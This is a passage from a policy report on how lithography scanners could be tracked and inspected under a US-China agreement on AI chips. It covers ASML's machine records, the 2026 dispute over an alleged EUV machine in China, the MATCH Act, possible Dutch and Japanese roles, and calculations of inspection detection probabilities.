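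A working machine also sends ASML data about its condition. Hawkins and Leonard report in *US tells ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip tool* that ASML says it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV machines. An alert shows that something has changed, but not where the machine is. A power cut or network fault could also break the connection, so ASML would have to call the fab or send someone to find out why. ASML has not published how often its machines lose contact. An owner might send false data from a machine it had taken apart, although it would have to imitate many sensor readings.

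Spare parts and service visits are harder to fake. Tin from the plasma slowly dirties the collector, the large mirror that gathers the EUV light, so fabs have to replace it regularly. ASML supplies the replacements and can record which machine each one is for. Its engineers also work on EUV machines so often that they would soon notice if one were missing. A fab that had secretly moved a machine would have to explain a lost connection, a halt in parts orders and a refusal to admit ASML's engineers, all at once.

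Makers stop getting most of this information when a fab retires a machine, because a machine that is switched off sends no data and needs no parts. ASML may take the machine back to refurbish it or strip it for spares, but someone then has to record where each main part goes so that it can still be traced.

### Why older machines are harder to follow

| Source of information | EUV machines | Older DUV machines |
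|---|---|---|
| Serial number and first buyer | ASML has them all | Divided between three makers |
| Shipping and installation | ASML's staff | Maker's staff at first, perhaps a dealer's later |
| Data connection | ASML says it monitors them all | Depends on the machine's age and owner |
| Spare parts | Mostly from ASML | Also from dealers and scrapped machines |
| Service visits | Frequent, by ASML | Sometimes by the owner or an independent firm |
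| Decommissioning | ASML is usually involved | The owner may sell or strip the machine without telling the maker |

Most of the scanners that ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Suppose a Japanese memory maker bought a dry scanner in 2004 and sold it in 2016 to a dealer, who sold it to a Chinese fab that does its own repairs. ASML's record of the scanner would be accurate up to 2016 but could be wrong after that.

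ASML's records can also miss unofficial upgrades. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese fabs had improved their ASML immersion machines with parts bought on the second-hand market, including wafer stages, the platforms that hold and move the wafer. An upgraded machine keeps its original serial number, even though it can align patterns more accurately than ASML's record shows. An inspector who relied on that record would count the machines correctly but underestimate what they could do.

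ASML probably knows much more about China's newer immersion machines than about the country's old dry ones. It sold most of the immersion machines directly to the fabs within the past five years, and its engineers can still maintain them. Hawkins and Leonard report that the Netherlands and Japan have resisted American requests to stop their engineers from repairing restricted equipment already in China, a rule that American companies have to follow. The requests go back to at least 2024, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). If ASML's engineers stopped visiting, its records of the immersion machines would soon go out of date.

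Much less is public about what Nikon and Canon record. Both report how many scanners they sell each year by type of light source, but neither has published a count of its machines by current location. They presumably have records of every machine's serial number and first buyer, and service histories for the machines they still maintain. Nikon's records matter more than Canon's because they include the immersion machines it sold to Intel. Canon's dry machines are less important to an agreement on AI chips, but their parts can still be useful. Restricted parts from both companies reportedly reached the Shenzhen EUV prototype, and neither company has said whether its records show how.

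### The 2026 dispute over an EUV machine in China

In April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, met ASML's senior leaders to discuss the company's US investments and other topics. He told them he was concerned that one of their EUV machines might have reached China. Lutnick and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, both wrote positively about the conversation on LinkedIn and did not mention EUV. The concern became public on 19 June, when Bloomberg published Hawkins and Leonard's report, based on accounts from people familiar with the talks.

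By then ASML had begun circulating a paper in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". In it, ASML counted 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 taken out of service, none of them in China. ASML also described the data connection and argued that customers could not remove or relocate a machine without its help, because the work required special handling procedures. In *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, Gore-Langton (2026) summarises the company's case that nobody could move such a machine, let alone run it, without ASML knowing.

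Several senior American officials, speaking anonymously, also said they had evidence that ASML had sent China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, along with components that could be used in them. They refused to show the evidence, saying it was too sensitive, and would not say whether they had seen signs of a complete machine. ASML denied the allegations and said it had never shipped to China an EUV machine or any part or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine".

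The officials' complaints went beyond EUV. They accused ASML of helping SwaySure, one of the fabs linked to Huawei, become less vulnerable to American rules, but gave no details. They also brought up ASML's rush to deliver immersion machines before Dutch restrictions took effect, although those sales were legal. Hawkins and Leonard asked why the government had not taken tougher action if it had evidence of a violation, and the officials declined to comment. The US government already had the power to make ASML stop working with SwaySure but had not used it.

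Many outside observers were sceptical, and Liu reports that some in the industry ridiculed the idea. Masahiro Wakasugi, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, pointed out that a fab would probably need other advanced foreign tools to make chips with the machine, and those are restricted too. He thought the American concern might reflect what Chinese engineers had achieved with older equipment. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times suggested that customs checks had mistaken DUV equipment or EUV parts for a complete EUV machine. He also thought the accusation might be meant to pressure ASML or win support for a bill in Congress that would further restrict its exports.

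Others in Washington were describing the EUV ban as a success. On 21 April John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to the secretary of state about ASML's other exports. In the letter, published in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges US Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), he credits American pressure with halting EUV shipments to China and calls that the most important chokepoint in the two countries' technology competition. But he was writing about sales, and a ban on sales could succeed even if one machine had been smuggled in.

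The Dutch government did not open an investigation. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, said on 19 June that the government had taken no action over the allegations and that customs would be responsible for any inquiry. A member of parliament then asked whether the United States had shared any evidence. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), a note by foreign ministry officials accompanying the draft reply, describes the Bloomberg article as passing on "rumours".

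The minister, Sjoerdsma, replied on 10 July in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026). He wrote that the authorities act when they have reason to, and that they currently had none. He would not say in public whether Washington had shared information. He agreed that unproven allegations and foreign pressure should not determine how the Netherlands controls its exports. Neither government is known to have published evidence or findings since.

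### What ASML's count could not settle

ASML's total of 340 EUV machines, as given in the paper, is plausible. Its annual accounts record about 300 sales from 2018 to 2025, it had sold perhaps 30 machines before that, and it sold more in early 2026. But this outside estimate could easily be wrong by five or ten machines, so it is too rough to settle a dispute about one machine.

The two published categories also leave it unclear whether some machines were counted. Two of the eight high-NA machines that ASML had shipped by January 2026 were not in operation, so neither category, read literally, would include them. ASML also has its own machines, such as those in the laboratory at its headquarters where TSMC and Intel test wafers, according to EDB's *Asia to remain center of chip industry despite West's push*. ASML may have counted all of these, but a formal declaration would need categories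 for machines in transit, in storage, under installation and at the maker.

ASML's case is weakest for the 26 retired machines. Its strongest arguments, that it would notice a lost connection and that a machine needs constant servicing, don't apply to machines that no longer run. The parts could also be more useful to China than the whole machine. Smooth mirrors are the Shenzhen project's main weakness. A standard EUV machine has six of them in the optics that focus the pattern, so 26 such machines would originally have had 156. There is no public evidence that any went to China, but a list of working machines could not rule it out.

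The allegation and the denial could also both be true as worded. The officials referred to components that "could be used" in EUV machines, while ASML denied shipping anything "specially designed" for them. A part that fits both DUV and EUV machines would match the officials' description without contradicting ASML. Equipment for transporting a machine is also not, strictly speaking, equipment used in it. Settling the question would require comparing a list of the disputed shipments with ASML's part numbers.

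ASML also has a financial interest in the answer, because it expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. The Asia Times columnist argues that this makes cheating less likely, because no sensible company would risk its Chinese business and export licences for one illegal sale. That is a good argument against a deliberate sale by ASML, but it is weaker if a customer or scrap dealer had parted with a machine, because ASML would then have had a reason to keep quiet about the loss.

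The claim was almost impossible to disprove because the American officials did not publicly name a site, a serial number or a date. Hawkins and Leonard describe ASML as trying to prove a negative. If Lutnick had named a building and China had allowed a visit, the visit could have settled whether the machine was there. Treaty inspectors would often have the same difficulty, because a government that learns of a hidden machine from a spy or an intercepted call will not want to reveal how it knows.

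ASML is based in the Netherlands, a US ally, works under Dutch export laws and makes some of its equipment in the United States. If Washington could not trust ASML's records about China, Beijing would have even less reason to trust its records about American fabs, especially since ASML depends on American technology and has often changed its business to comply with American rules. Both governments would want to check the records themselves.

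### What an independent check could add

| Check | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare serial numbers with export licences and suppliers' deliveries | A machine that ASML left off its list | A listed machine that has since moved |
| Visit every site on the list | A machine missing from its recorded location | A machine that was never on the list |
| Trace the 26 retired machines and their main parts | A machine or mirror that someone resold | Spare parts that were never installed |
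| Examine customs records of the disputed shipments | Whether ASML sent the equipment to China | Goods that went through other companies or countries |

Auditors could start with the serial numbers, which they could check without entering a fab. Zeiss's delivery records would be especially useful because a machine can't print without the mirrors Zeiss supplies. If Zeiss had delivered 350 sets of optics and ASML listed 340 machines, the auditors would ask about the extra ten sets, which might be spares or parts of unfinished machines. The comparison would not be fully independent, because ASML owns almost a quarter of Zeiss's chip-optics business.

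Visiting a sample of the machines would not be enough. If one of the 314 were missing, inspectors who chose 50 at random would have a 16% chance of finding out. To reach 90% they would have to check 283, so they might as well check them all. The machines are in a fairly small number of large fabs, which reduces the work. At 20 machines a day, a team would need 16 working days, plus travel. Nobody could move an EUV machine from one fab to another in that time to have it counted twice.

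Washington could order or negotiate some of these checks without China's agreement, because most of the machines are in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Fabs there might object to revealing exactly what equipment they use to the US government, or to a team that included their competitors' suppliers. But makers can sometimes share commercial information with a government body, as ASML did with the House Select Committee on the CCP. A neutral auditor could receive the full list in confidence and publish only the result.

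Even a perfect audit would establish only what had happened to ASML's own machines. It would not cover the Shenzhen prototype, whatever ASML parts that contains. It would also miss stolen designs, because copying files does not change which machines are on a list of serial numbers. Gore-Langton notes that a US court found in 2018 that a competitor founded by former ASML employees had stolen company secrets. An American official could therefore accept the whole audited list and still suspect that China had an EUV machine.

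### Better records of American machines than of Chinese ones

| Machines | Approximate number | Do foreign makers have a sales record? | How current is the record likely to be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV in the United States | 40 | Yes, ASML | Very current |
| Immersion in the United States | Unknown | Yes, ASML and Nikon | Mostly current |
| Imported immersion in China | 300 or more | Yes, mainly ASML | Fairly current while the maker services them |
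| Chinese-made immersion | 25 by the end of 2027, if Aishengna meets its targets | No | No record |
| Chinese-made EUV | At least one prototype | No | No record |

The makers' records could cover almost every American scanner that an agreement would be likely to limit, except experimental equipment such as Substrate's. In China, they could cover most of the existing immersion scanners but none of the machines that worry Washington most. If ASML and Nikon gave both governments the same information, China could use it to check almost all of the American declaration, while the United States could check only the imported machines in China's.

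That difference will grow if Chinese fabs replace foreign machines with domestic ones. If the number of imported immersion machines stays at 300 and Aishengna keeps building 20 a year after 2027, China will have 85 domestic machines by the end of 2030, and 22% of its immersion fleet will be missing from foreign sales records.

Export controls may speed this up. In Euronext's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught US China squeeze*, Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Center argues that American controls unintentionally "created a business case for Chinese lithography". Congress is considering a ban on ASML's remaining immersion sales to China. If it passes, Chinese fabs would have to buy any additional immersion machines from Chinese makers or second-hand. ASML would have no sales records for the Chinese-made machines, and its records for the second-hand ones might be outdated.

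## What part could the Netherlands and Japan play?

The Netherlands and Japan control exports of scanners from their territory, and both already use that power to keep the best ones out of China. In an inspection agreement, they could also keep the machine records, lend experts, join as full parties, or stop supplying parts to a country that cheats. No government is known to have proposed any of these roles, so the closest precedents are the existing export rules and some older nuclear trade arrangements.

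### What the two governments already control

The European Union lists EUV machines as dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses and need an export licence. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

The EU list did not cover immersion machines in 2023, so the Dutch government wrote its own rule that year, the Regulation on Advanced Semiconductor Production Equipment. The rule sorts machines by overlay, the error in aligning a new pattern with one the same machine has already printed. Multi-patterning depends on small overlay errors, so overlay is a better test of what a scanner can do than wavelength alone.

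| Government text | In force | Lithography machines that need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| EU dual-use list | Before 2019 | EUV |
| Dutch regulation | September 2023 | Immersion, overlay of 1.5 nm or less (ASML's NXT:2000i and later) |
| Dutch amendment | September 2024 | Immersion, overlay up to 2.4 nm (adds the NXT:1970i and 1980i) |
| Japanese trade ministry ordinance | July 2023 | Advanced immersion, among 23 types of chipmaking equipment |

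The Japanese ordinance lets exporters use a simplified licence for 42 countries and territories. It does not name China, but China is not on that list, so each sale there needs separate approval. The Dutch and Japanese governments both acted after a meeting in Washington in January 2023, where they reportedly reached an informal agreement with the United States. They have never published its terms.

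These rules allow the governments to refuse a sale but do not require them to. China bought an estimated 75 to 90 immersion machines in 2025, when both Dutch rules were in force, so the Dutch government must have approved many of those exports.

The Dutch regulation also covers software and technology for using the listed machines, and European export law defines "use" to include installation, maintenance and repair. The Dutch government could therefore restrict much of ASML's servicing in China without a new law, but it has mostly let the work continue. American rules are stricter. Since October 2022 they have barred US citizens and residents from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, even if they work for a foreign company such as ASML.

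### What the MATCH Act would change

In April 2026 members of both American parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, a bill to make the allies' rules as strict as American ones. Pete Ricketts, one of its Senate sponsors, argued that American restrictions are stronger than those of close allies and that this puts American companies last (Senator Ricketts's office, 2026).

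The original bill would have banned exports of DUV machines to all of China and restricted five Chinese chip companies by name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have had 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States extended its own rules to their machines. A March draft of the bill, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), would also have had allies require licences for all servicing at certain Chinese fabs, with a policy of refusing them.

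Lawmakers have since softened the servicing rule. A scaled-back version still required licences but dropped the policy of refusing them, according to *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. In June Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, offered a longer text for the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026) would give allies 240 days, which the commerce secretary could extend once by up to 60. It would exempt exports to existing fabs in China that belong to foreign companies, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, and would expire after five years.

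Baumgartner's text is unclear about servicing. Its main provisions require a licence but don't specify how officials should decide whether to grant one. A later reporting clause requires officials to certify that they judge servicing requests by "the same standard" as exports, which would mean a presumption of refusal. News reports often describe the bill as ending servicing altogether.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the MATCH Act on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). By July the bill was due to go into the Senate's defence bill with two others on AI chips (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the final package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal,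 2026) reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the text could appear within days. Congress is due to vote on the MATCH Act before the end of December.

If the MATCH Act passes, an American president would have less to offer China in a negotiation. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that an administration can now change chip controls as it pleases, but could hardly change controls that Congress had put into law. A licence requirement would still let officials approve servicing in return for access to Chinese fabs, but a ban would not.

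### How the suppliers and China have responded

The Dutch government objects more to Washington setting controls on China than to the controls themselves. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". In December the lower house of parliament took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress (Nieuws.nl, *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen*, 2026). The cabinet then announced its own letter, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the US bill extremely unwise and, given the existing rules, unnecessary (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026).

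The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington against the Match Act. According to Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, the Netherlands had hoped to reassure Congress in June by joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains. Japan is also a member. Less is publicly known about Japan's view of the bill, but it has also resisted American requests to stop repairs in China, and Nikon and Canon are among the bill's main targets, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

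ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. He has an obvious interest in that argument. Darroch reports that JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because of the bill. But Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* that a Chinese industry expert quoted by the state-run Global Times also expects Chinese scanners to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030.

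Beijing condemned the bill in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). China also adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. IO+ notes that ASML could then break Chinese rules by obeying American ones, and vice versa. An inspection agreement would need to settle that conflict before ASML took on any role in a Chinese fab.

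### Keeping the machine records

Reporting exports is the easiest role to arrange because nuclear exporters already do it. Under the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of IAEA rules that most countries have accepted, governments report their exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter. The IAEA can then ask the importing country to confirm what arrived. The Netherlands and Japan could report each scanner's model, serial number and destination in the same way, and inspectors could compare those reports with the American and Chinese declarations.

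Dutch licence files would not be enough on their own. If China's purchases were spread evenly through 2024, it bought about 28 immersion machines after the September rule change. With the 75 to 90 it bought in 2025, that makes roughly 100 to 120 of the 255 to 270 machines it bought from 2021 to 2025. The Dutch government would also have files on some of the newest models from late 2023, but for most older machines it would have to use ASML's records. The Netherlands might need a new law to make ASML hand over confidential customer information.

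The role would work best if inspectors treated a mismatch with Dutch figures as a reason to ask questions. The Netherlands would not have to decide whether a missing machine had been hidden or scrapped, and either the United States or China could challenge its figures with shipping papers or a visit.

### Lending inspectors and experts

A Dutch or Japanese expert could serve as an inspector, with a say in the findings, or as a technical escort who identifies the equipment and leaves the judgement to others. Escorts would be especially useful for spotting unofficial upgrades, which an ASML engineer would recognise.

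Staff from the Dutch and Japanese makers could inspect only imported machines. SMIC would be very unlikely to let ASML's engineers examine an Aishengna scanner, because the two makers are becoming competitors, and Substrate, in California, would object for the same reason. Retired engineers and civil servants would be less of a threat, but they would still learn about a rival's design. For machines made in China or the United States, the parties would need other experts or a much more limited inspection, such as counting the machines from the doorway.

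The Netherlands and Japan worked on a similar problem from 1980 to 1983, when they joined the United States, Britain, West Germany, Australia, Euratom and the IAEA in a project on inspecting centrifuge plants that enrich uranium. The countries agreed that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls, normally within two hours of asking. Inspectors would make a limited number of these visits and follow an agreed route. They could look for pipework changes that might allow higher enrichment, and they would not need to study how the centrifuges worked. A similar rule for fabs could let inspectors count scanners and look for new ones while the operator covered the masks and screens.

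Experts would also need protection from their own governments' intelligence services. United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq lost much of their credibility in 1999, after newspapers reported that American intelligence had used their operation to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. A similar discovery in a Chinese fab could end the inspections there, and ASML could lose its remaining business in the country.

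### Joining as full parties

The Netherlands already shares control of one sensitive technology through Urenco, a company that enriches uranium. In 1970 the Netherlands, Britain and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo to pool their work on centrifuges. A joint committee of the three governments supervises the company and must agree unanimously on important matters, including transfers of technology to other countries. When Urenco built a plant in New Mexico, the centrifuges came as sealed units that the Americans could use but not open.

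Urenco also had a serious failure in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan. The designs became the basis for the country's enrichment programme. The governments controlled the finished machines better than the knowledge of how to make them. Scanners present the same difficulty, and a seat on a treaty committee would not solve it.

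Another reason Urenco is an imperfect model is that its three governments were allies who each contributed technology and wanted the same product, while the United States and China would be rival customers. If they sat on a committee with the Netherlands and Japan, China would face three allied governments and would probably insist on a veto. The United States would want one too, and either country could then block a finding against itself.

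Full membership would also expose the suppliers to inspection. Japan has EUV machines, including at Rapidus, a new chipmaker in Hokkaido, and would have to declare them. The Netherlands would have to open ASML's factory and test laboratories in Veldhoven. Because EU law governs exports of dual-use goods, other European governments and the European Commission would probably want a say.

A separate agreement would avoid most of these problems. The INF host states signed one to admit Soviet inspectors. The Netherlands and Japan could promise to report exports and let the United States and China count the machines leaving their factories, but they would have no vote on violations. The agreement would not cover Dutch and Japanese chip production, so China might ask for a limit on how many of those chips American companies could buy.

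### Supplying or withholding parts

Suppliers could also make inspection a condition of sale. Nuclear exporters have done this since before the NPT, under IAEA rules from the 1960s called INFCIRC/66. These safeguards cover a particular plant or shipment rather than a country's whole nuclear industry. In 1978 a group of supplier countries agreed that, for the most sensitive technologies, buyers should also accept safeguards on plants they later built to the same design.

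The Dutch government could adapt both ideas. It could license a scanner only if the buyer agreed to admit inspectors for as long as the machine existed, and extend that duty to copies. But ASML has already sold China hundreds of immersion machines without such a condition, so the government could now attach it only to things that fabs still want, such as new machines, spare parts and upgrades. India and Pakistan also accepted INFCIRC/66 safeguards on imported reactors but developed bombs with other plants. China could similarly open its ASML machines to inspection while building its own machines elsewhere.

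Pakistan's first nuclear power station shows what can happen when a supplier stops helping. Canada built it in Karachi, and it opened in 1972 under INFCIRC/66 safeguards. Canada stopped supplying fuel and parts in 1976 because Pakistan would not accept wider safeguards. Pakistan learned to make its own fuel and kept the reactor running, at times at reduced power, until 2021. The IAEA could still inspect the plant, but in 1981 it reported that it could no longer be sure of detecting a diversion of fuel, partly because Pakistan was making the fuel itself.

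Scanners are more complicated than that reactor and need frequent adjustment, so a cutoff could have a larger effect. Nobody has published a good estimate of how fast China's machines would fail. In the table's scenario, China starts with 300 working immersion machines, loses a fixed share of those still running each year, and gets no new ones.

| Share lost each year | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
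|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 | 219 | 177 |
| 20% | 240 | 154 | 98 |
| 30% | 210 | 103 | 50 |

Huawei's AI chip target for 2026 would need an estimated 20 to 50 of these machines. Even if China lost 30% of its machines a year, it would still have about 50 after roughly five years, enough to meet that target if it reserved them for AI chips and had the other equipment it needed. Chipmakers that supply cars and appliances would suffer first. Fabs could also use parts from broken scanners to keep others running, as airlines do with old aircraft. But machines with worn parts might still run yet align too poorly for multi-patterning, and AI production would then fall sooner than the table indicates.

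A cutoff is therefore a poor response to a violation that needs stopping quickly. It might work better for the suppliers to guarantee parts and servicing to any country that passed its inspections, which would give Chinese fabs some protection from new export controls. The United States would have to agree not to block those supplies, and after the MATCH Act that might require Congress to change the law.

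### Whose parts are they?

The Netherlands and Japan could not give that guarantee alone, because ASML depends on suppliers in other countries.

| Part | Maker | Country | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV light source | Cymer, owned by ASML | United States | ASML's DUV machines |
| DUV light source | Gigaphoton | Japan | Nikon's machines and some of ASML's |
| Lenses and mirrors | Zeiss | Germany | ASML's DUV and EUV machines |
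| Laser for the EUV source | Trumpf | Germany | ASML's EUV machines |

Germany would need to take part in any guarantee that covered EUV, since the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf are ASML's only suppliers of the mirrors and lasers. The United States has even more influence. Fedasiuk and Torres note in their American Enterprise Institute paper that Cymer's products could give Washington a legal basis to control exports of Dutch machines. Baumgartner would extend American jurisdiction to any foreign machine that contains American controlled content, or chips designed or made with American technology. Almost any modern scanner would meet one of those tests.

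In theory, a cutoff would hurt the United States more than China. Every production scanner in American fabs is imported, and the EUV machines among them rely heavily on ASML's parts, while a growing share of China's scanners will be domestic if Aishengna keeps to its plans. But the Netherlands could hardly punish an American violation this way, because the United States could stop Cymer's deliveries in return. The United States also gives the Netherlands military protection through NATO, and Japan through a separate treaty. Beijing would see that only China was likely to face the penalty, although both countries had agreed to it.

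### Why both sides would distrust the suppliers

China has recent reasons to doubt Dutch neutrality. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used a 1952 emergency law to take powers over Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, saying there were serious failings in how it was run. A court in Amsterdam soon suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short. The minister suspended the order in November, but the fight over control of the company continued.

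Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to be exempted from US trade restrictions. The Dutch government denied that it had acted under American pressure. Nexperia makes simple chips, not scanners, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether a Dutch official would resist similar pressure over an inspection report. ASML also gave its Chinese sales data to the House Select Committee on the CCP, which used them to argue for tighter controls.

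By contrast, some American officials suspect ASML of helping Chinese customers more than it admits, a suspicion that surfaced in the 2026 dispute over an EUV machine. The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act has probably reinforced the view in Congress that the Netherlands puts ASML's business first. It may also have persuaded some people in Beijing that the Dutch are not simply carrying out American policy.

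This distrust matters much less for roles in which both parties can check the facts, such as whether a serial number in a Dutch export file is on a machine in Wuxi. It matters more for deciding whether a missing machine justifies cutting off a country's spare parts. That is a matter of judgement, and neither party would want to leave it to a supplier that the other might influence. The parties could keep the suppliers out of that decision by agreeing in advance what would trigger a cutoff, such as a refusal to admit inspectors within ten days. They would still rely on the Dutch and Japanese governments to carry it out.

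### What a servicing ban would cost inspectors

A strong argument for a servicing ban is that stopping new sales does little about the several hundred machines already in China. Fedasiuk and Torres write that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own staff, and that without a servicing ban China's fleet could keep running indefinitely.

But the same maintenance visits put people who know the machines inside Chinese fabs. If each machine needs two visits a year, a fleet of 300 would need about 600. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and ABACC carried out 119 in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because one trip to a fab can cover many scanners and some fabs do their own maintenance. Even so, ASML's engineers probably see more of China's immersion fleet in a year than treaty inspectors would.

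The engineers who service the machines don't currently gather information for an inspectorate. They go where the customer sends them, and a fab with an undeclared Chinese scanner would have no reason to take them near it. ASML has also promised its customers confidentiality. Many of its employees in China are Chinese citizens, and China's counter-espionage law, which the government broadened in 2023, could make it dangerous for them to report what they see to a foreign government. If fabs thought that engineers were informing on them, they might refuse the visits and accept worse performance from the machines.

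A ban could make later inspections harder in another way. Critics quoted by IO+ warn that Chinese chipmakers might respond by taking apart, modifying and copying the scanners they have. Inspectors who arrived a few years later could find machines containing parts from several others, and empty frames whose optics had been taken to a laboratory.

If an inspection agreement is unlikely, information about the fleet is worth less than slowing its production, so the loss of information is a weak objection to a ban on maintenance. The objection is stronger if talks might begin within a few years, and licences would then be more useful than a ban. The Netherlands could approve maintenance on condition that the fab allowed ASML to report the machine's serial number, location and main replacement parts, and could ask American fabs for the same report. A Chinese fab that refused to identify a scanner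 would have to maintain it without ASML.

That offer is worth most while Chinese fabs still need ASML's help. After a long ban, they would have trained their own technicians and found other sources of parts, so the Netherlands would have much less to offer in exchange for information.

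## How could inspection rights be balanced?

The United States and China would have to agree on how many inspections each would accept, and an equal number could give them very different chances of catching a violation. In an invented example, Side A declares 12 sites with scanners, Side B declares 40, and each accepts eight routine inspections a year. As in the first section's example, inspectors choose sites at random, never visit the same site twice in a year, and detect any violation at a site they visit.

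### Eight visits for each side

If d of a side's N declared sites are in violation and inspectors make n visits, their chance of finding at least one violation is:

chance of detection = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N, and C(N − d, n) is the number of those choices that include none of the d sites in violation. There are 495 ways to choose eight of Side A's 12 sites. If two sites are in violation, 45 of those choices include neither, so the inspectors have a 91% chance of finding at least one.

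| Sites in violation | Side A: 8 visits to 12 sites | Side B: 8 visits to 40 sites | Side B: 27 visits to 40 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 20% | 68% |
| 2 | 91% | 36% | 90% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% | 97% |

With equal rights, Side B is more than three times as likely to catch a single violation as Side A. To give both sides the same chance, Side B would have to accept about 27 visits a year while Side A still accepted eight. If there were only enough inspectors for 16 visits in total, they could make four to Side A and 12 to Side B. Side B would then have a 33% chance of catching a violation, and Side A a 30% chance. But Side B would accept more visits than under equal rights, and its chance of catching Side A would be halved.

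Repeating the inspections every year would help, as long as the violation stayed in the same place. Side A's inspectors would need five years to reach the 67% chance of finding it that Side B's inspectors have after one year. In five years, at the rate given in the first section, an undeclared immersion scanner could expose enough layers for about 145,000 7-nanometre wafers.

Some violations leave evidence only briefly. *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021) calculates the chance that random IAEA inspections detect misuse of a nuclear plant before the evidence disappears. If one of Side B's fabs secretly printed AI chips on declared machines and the evidence lasted 60 days, inspectors making a total of eight random visits a year across 40 sites would have only about a 3% chance of reaching that fab in time.

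Inspectors can learn more from each visit if the operator has to commit to its figures beforehand. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes a system in which a nuclear plant sends the IAEA a daily declaration through a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors who arrive at short notice can compare the plant with that day's declaration. A fab could send a daily list of its scanners and their positions, which it couldn't alter after learning of a visit.

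The invented case also assumes that inspectors see everything at a site. If a violation could be anywhere in a fab's scanner area and the fab closed off a fifth of that area, the 67% chance of detection would fall to 53%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the designs of data centres for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Inspectors could check a fab's floor plans in the same way.

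### Violations at undeclared sites

A violation may also be at a site that its owner never declared. Let u be the probability of that, p the chance of detection at declared sites, and q the chance of finding a violation at an undeclared one:

chance of detection = (1 − u) × p + u × q

Suppose Side B has accepted 27 visits, so that p is about 67% for both sides, and that q is 10% for both. If u is 0.1 for Side A and 0.5 for Side B, Side B's inspectors have a 61% chance of catching Side A, while Side A's inspectors have a 38% chance of catching Side B. To close that gap, Side A's inspectors would have to raise q to about 55%. More routine visits alone wouldn't close it, because visiting all 40 declared sites every year would raise their overall chance only to 55%.

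Washington would probably assume a higher u for China than Beijing would accept. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) expect open societies to be easier to monitor without inspections, partly because a free press already reports much of what happens there. But the United States also has classified programmes, and neither government could prove its estimate of u to the other.

The value of q is uncertain too. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, calls measuring it an "unsolved task" even for nuclear inspectors, who have decades of experience. Inspectors could assume they do as well at undeclared sites as at declared ones, but they could hardly test that. They could also count past successes and failures, but few cases are known. Updating an estimate as evidence arrived would require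 a starting probability of cheating, which nobody knows.

Listner and colleagues also consider dividing intelligence work into five steps: planning, collecting, processing, analysing and passing on information. If each step independently had a 90% chance of success, all five would succeed 59% of the time. Side A would therefore need a nearly 90% chance of success at every step to reach the 55% in the example.

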